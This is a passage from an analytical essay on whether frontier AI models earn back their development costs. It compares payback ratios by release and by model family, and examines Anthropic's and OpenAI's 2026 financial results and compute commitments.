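A single release is too small a unit for customers like the bank, and release schedules are another reason not to use it. GPT-4.5's final training run alone took somewhere between 13 and 24 weeks, so a company that releases a model every eight weeks must have several in development at once, with overlapping costs. A model family, meaning all the versions that share a base model, avoids much of this difficulty because the company pays for the base once and customers who upgrade within the family are still counted.

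A single release is still a better unit than a model family when customers choose it by name and can easily leave, or when it has no real successor. Grouping GPT-4.5 with a later successful model would hide that OpenAI spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model few people bought.

Using families does not rescue GPT-5, because the GPT-5 bundle, which ends where a new base model may begin, is roughly a family already.

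Longer units do make a growing company look better, but for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose that monthly gross profit G and monthly R&D spending R both grow by a factor γ each month, and that T months of development precede T months of sales. Then

payback ratio = (G ÷ R) × γ^T

If G is 40% of R and both grow by 8% a month, roughly as fast as OpenAI's R&D grew in 2025, a model with a four-month cycle has a ratio of 0.54 and a family with a twelve-month cycle has a ratio of 1.0. The company's monthly income and spending are the same in both cases. The family breaks even only because its sales come later, when the company is larger. If growth stopped, both ratios would fall to 0.4.

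## What company accounts imply for further investment

Outsiders cannot draw up full accounts for a single AI model, but they can apply a rougher test using the company's accounts. If this quarter's sales cover the cost of serving users and this quarter's research, and research spending has been growing, then those sales more than cover the smaller amount spent developing the models now on sale. By late 2026 Anthropic seemed to pass this test, and OpenAI clearly did not.

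### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it sells shares to the US public, is dated 26 October and covers results up to the end of June. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The compute figures below come from *Anthropic* (2026), a company profile by the research firm Sacra, and *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), by Cape Fear Advisors.

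| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Other operating costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | $3.0 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | $5.0 billion | +$974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | $7.7 billion | −$567 million |

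Compute costs were a much larger share of revenue in 2025, at 172% in the first nine months and nearly 150% in the last quarter, based on the revenue per dollar of compute reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The share fell because revenue grew faster than compute costs, especially in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue rose 144% and compute costs rose 64%. In the third quarter, compute costs grew faster, rising 77% while revenue rose 47%.

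Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on short-term compute purchases and a charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. It bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of the quarter's compute bill, and says this costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. The donation-matching charge was $2.0 billion and non-cash. Nolan reported that the operating margin, excluding that charge and stock-based pay but including R&D costs, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third.

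The net loss was far larger, at $104.0 billion over nine months. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) attributes $94.3 billion of it to convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar contracts. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed these investors became worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same nine months.

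Anthropic does not appear to separate R&D compute from inference in the filing. Sacra warns that gross margin can't be calculated from the compute line, because it covers more than serving customers. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic discloses neither the number of tokens it processes nor its cost per token.

The best available estimate of how Anthropic divides its compute spending is from Epoch AI, which used press reports to estimate that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The filing implies a total of about $7.4 billion for that year, so R&D took roughly 55% to 60%. The $0.6 billion difference between the totals may be inference for non-paying users, which Anthropic reportedly lists separately.

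### From company profit to model payback

When a company makes an operating profit after R&D, as Anthropic did in the second quarter, its gross profit must have exceeded its R&D. This is true however Anthropic divided its compute between inference and R&D, because moving a dollar from inference to R&D raises gross profit and R&D equally. Gross profit also exceeded R&D in the third quarter if the donation charge counts as neither inference nor R&D, because revenue exceeded all other costs by $1.4 billion.

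Whether gross profit also covered the earlier R&D, and by how much, depends on the lag between research and sales. The next table compares third-quarter gross profit with R&D in three different quarters, assuming that R&D's share of compute stayed constant. It counts all costs except compute and the donation charge as R&D, which overstates development cost because some of that money went to sales and administration.

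| R&D share of compute | Gross margin, third quarter | Payback ratio with no lag | With a lag of one quarter | With a lag of two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 1.15 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 55% | 74% | 1.13 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 83% | 1.11 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The R&D share greatly affects the gross margin but barely changes the payback ratio, which depends much more on the lag. The lag is probably at least one or two quarters, since over 80% of third-quarter revenue came from versions less than six months old, and Anthropic must have done most of the research for those versions before their release. Some of the research took place earlier, when Anthropic was spending less, so a longer lag would raise the ratio.

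Even if all third-quarter compute was inference, an unrealistically unfavourable split, the ratio at two quarters stays above 1. Gross profit would then be $7.1 billion, more than the $6.4 billion that Anthropic spent on everything in the first quarter. The $0.7 billion difference leaves little room for error, because serving costs may include more than compute. Over 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that the company does not disclose what it pays each of them.

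Growth accounts for most of the high ratios. If revenue and spending levelled off, the lag would no longer affect the ratio, which would fall to about 1.1. The calculation also compares one quarter of research spending with one quarter of sales, which makes sense only if Anthropic keeps releasing models at a similar pace.

The conclusion also requires R&D to be growing, which is less certain for R&D compute than it appears from the totals. If R&D took 55% of compute in the first quarter and inference compute then grew in line with revenue, spending on R&D compute stayed at about $1.9 billion in the second quarter before rising to $4.4 billion in the third. Anthropic may therefore have made its first operating profit in a quarter when customer demand left little extra compute for research.

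Leased equipment will make later accounts harder to interpret. Anthropic used to buy most of its compute as a cloud service and record the expense as capacity became available. It has now signed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, and it will spread their cost over time, like the cost of an investment. An even spread would come to about $32 billion a year once all the equipment is running, or four fifths of Anthropic's annual compute bill at the third-quarter rate. If the chips generate most of their revenue in the first two or three years, spreading the cost evenly will make early profits look too high. Where accounting rules treat part of a lease payment as interest, that part does not reduce operating profit.

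Even if Anthropic's models together paid for themselves, one very successful version of Claude could have covered the cost of several weak ones.

### OpenAI's 2026 results

In the first quarter of 2026, the latest period for which it has a published R&D figure, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion, cost of revenue of $3.5 billion and R&D costs of $8.6 billion, according to shareholder documents described by 龙 (2026) in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. Its gross profit of $2.2 billion covered about a quarter of R&D. The gross margin was 39%, up from 33% a year earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* has the same figures.

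Comparing OpenAI's gross profit with its R&D spending from an earlier quarter raises its payback ratio, but the ratio is still below 1. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025, according to Zitron's audited figures. If that spending grew smoothly at 2.5 times a year, it was about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and $5.2 billion in the third. Dividing gross profit in the first quarter of 2026 by these amounts gives a payback ratio of 0.67 with a one-year lag and 0.42 with a half-year lag.

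Sales have since picked up, with revenue reaching $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the adjusted operating margin, which counts R&D as a cost, improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third, but the adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The adjusted figures exclude stock-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the third-quarter loss to about $13.5 billion. Even at a gross margin of 70%, third-quarter revenue would have produced only $7 billion of gross profit, less than OpenAI had spent on R&D two quarters earlier.

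As Dina points out, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are not directly comparable. When a partner sells OpenAI's models, OpenAI sometimes records only its share of the sale, whereas Anthropic's revenue includes what its cloud partners sell. This accounting difference makes Anthropic look larger, but it can't explain a gap of more than $13 billion between the companies' adjusted operating results.

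### If development can never stop

Patel objects to Amodei that a lab which stops developing soon loses its margins. This objection applies even if every model has a payback ratio well above 1. On this view, R&D is a permanent running cost, and the company can't pass the profit on one model to shareholders because it has to spend that profit, and usually more, on the next. In the earlier derivation, the relevant quantity is therefore k − g rather than k − 1. Anthropic seems to agree that it faces this pressure, as Mowshowitz reads its filing as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its research.

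Patel is right about the company's cash, but the payback ratio still shows whether a lab could become profitable by letting its costs level off while it keeps developing models. His objection is therefore strongest against anyone who presents profit per model as profit that investors could collect today.

The main reply to the permanent-cost objection depends on cost growth slowing. OpenAI's R&D spending rose about 2.6-fold in the year to early 2026, on the smooth-growth estimate above, and Anthropic's compute bill rose 77% in a single quarter. A lab that slowed its spending growth alone would risk falling behind. If investors became reluctant to fund any of the labs, however, all of them would have to slow down, and an existing model could stay competitive for longer. The objection is therefore more serious for one company than for the industry.

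Defenders of the labs can also argue that few companies can pay for frontier development, and that a small number of sellers might avoid competing away all their profit. Recent prices give this argument only limited support. Anthropic estimates that price reductions on new versions and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI's recovery depended partly on aggressive price cuts. Cheaper open-weight models also limit what the leaders can charge.

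The evidence is mixed on whether business customers would keep paying through a weak release. Amodei has argued that businesses are a more reliable source of revenue than consumers, and PitchBook's argument about switching costs supports him. But Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases change which model is better. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so it would be hurt if even a few of them did the same.

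Cheaper inference raises the payback ratio unless competition forces the lab to pass the whole saving on to customers. OpenAI's rising gross margin suggests that the company kept some of it. Knowledge carried into later models should make them cheaper to develop, so part of today's R&D is an investment that outlasts any one model. But rivals learn from the same advances, and so far the labs have spent any savings on larger models and more experiments. Cheaper inference and reusable knowledge make it more plausible that a lab could afford to fund R&D indefinitely, but they don't show that its R&D spending will ever fall.

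Sevilla and colleagues compare the AI companies with Uber, which lost money for many years and then became profitable. Uber's history shows that long losses don't prove a business is bad and that investors can be right to wait, but it doesn't show that they are right to wait for AI labs to earn back their spending. Uber spent heavily to attract drivers and passengers, and when it cut that spending it still had a network that was hard to copy. A lab that cut its R&D would have a model that competitors could match within months.

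### Paying for compute before the revenue arrives

Amodei's account of steady-state profit, in his February 2026 interview with Patel, depends on the lab forecasting demand correctly. His example lab spends $100 billion on compute and earns $150 billion in revenue, but it has to order the compute before it knows the revenue. If demand exceeds its forecast, it can move chips from research to inference and make a larger profit. If revenue is only $100 billion, it breaks even, and below that it loses money even if nothing has gone wrong with its models.

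Amodei also explained why he would not buy as much compute as Anthropic's growth seemed to justify. Revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and if that continued, it could pass $1 trillion in the time it takes to build and reserve data centers. But Amodei said that a lab that bought $1 trillion of compute a year on that forecast would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Fivefold annual growth instead of tenfold, or a one-year delay, would be enough to ruin it.

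Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that must pay for its leased planes whether or not it fills the seats. In 2026 Anthropic seems to have ordered too little. In February, Ma estimated its revenue for the year at around $10 billion, but it took in $33.2 billion in nine months. It therefore had to rent $5.0 billion of expensive compute in one quarter, a significant expense but far from enough to bankrupt it. Since ordering too much could bankrupt the company, it makes sense for a lab to order somewhat less than it expects to need.

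It is hard to tell how cautious Anthropic has actually been, because the published totals for its commitments cover different things:

- Anthropic's own total is $895.4 billion. It includes purchase commitments and leases, even those that Anthropic signed after 30 September and leases that have not yet begun. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure.
- Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion dates from October, when Anthropic had left the total blank in its filing, so it is presumably his own estimate from the individual contracts.
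- Tully's $630 billion covers seven infrastructure contracts and equipment leases in the October filing. About 70% of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable.
- A total of $518 billion has also circulated. It is smaller than Tully's seven contracts, so it must leave some commitments out. It may exclude leases that have not begun, but its exact scope is unclear.

Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that it expects to pay under arrangements without fixed dollar commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). OpenAI had about $665 billion in commitments at the end of 2025, running to 2030.

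The dates of the payments matter more than the total. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, about as much as its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate ($68 billion). It expects to incur about $378 billion more by the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year. If compute spending stayed at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue to cover that, roughly three times its current level. Williams likewise concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

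If revenue instead stayed at $68 billion and other costs did not grow, Anthropic would spend about $70 billion a year more than it earned, starting in late 2027. The $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit it had in September 2026 would then run out before the end of 2029, not counting money from its stock-market listing.

Anthropic could probably cut some of this spending. About $213.8 billion of the commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining finance, or carry termination rights. Nearly all of those payments fall after September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop its two compute agreements with SpaceX first, which cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From early 2027 either side can end them with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX might leave before Anthropic's cheaper long-term capacity is ready.
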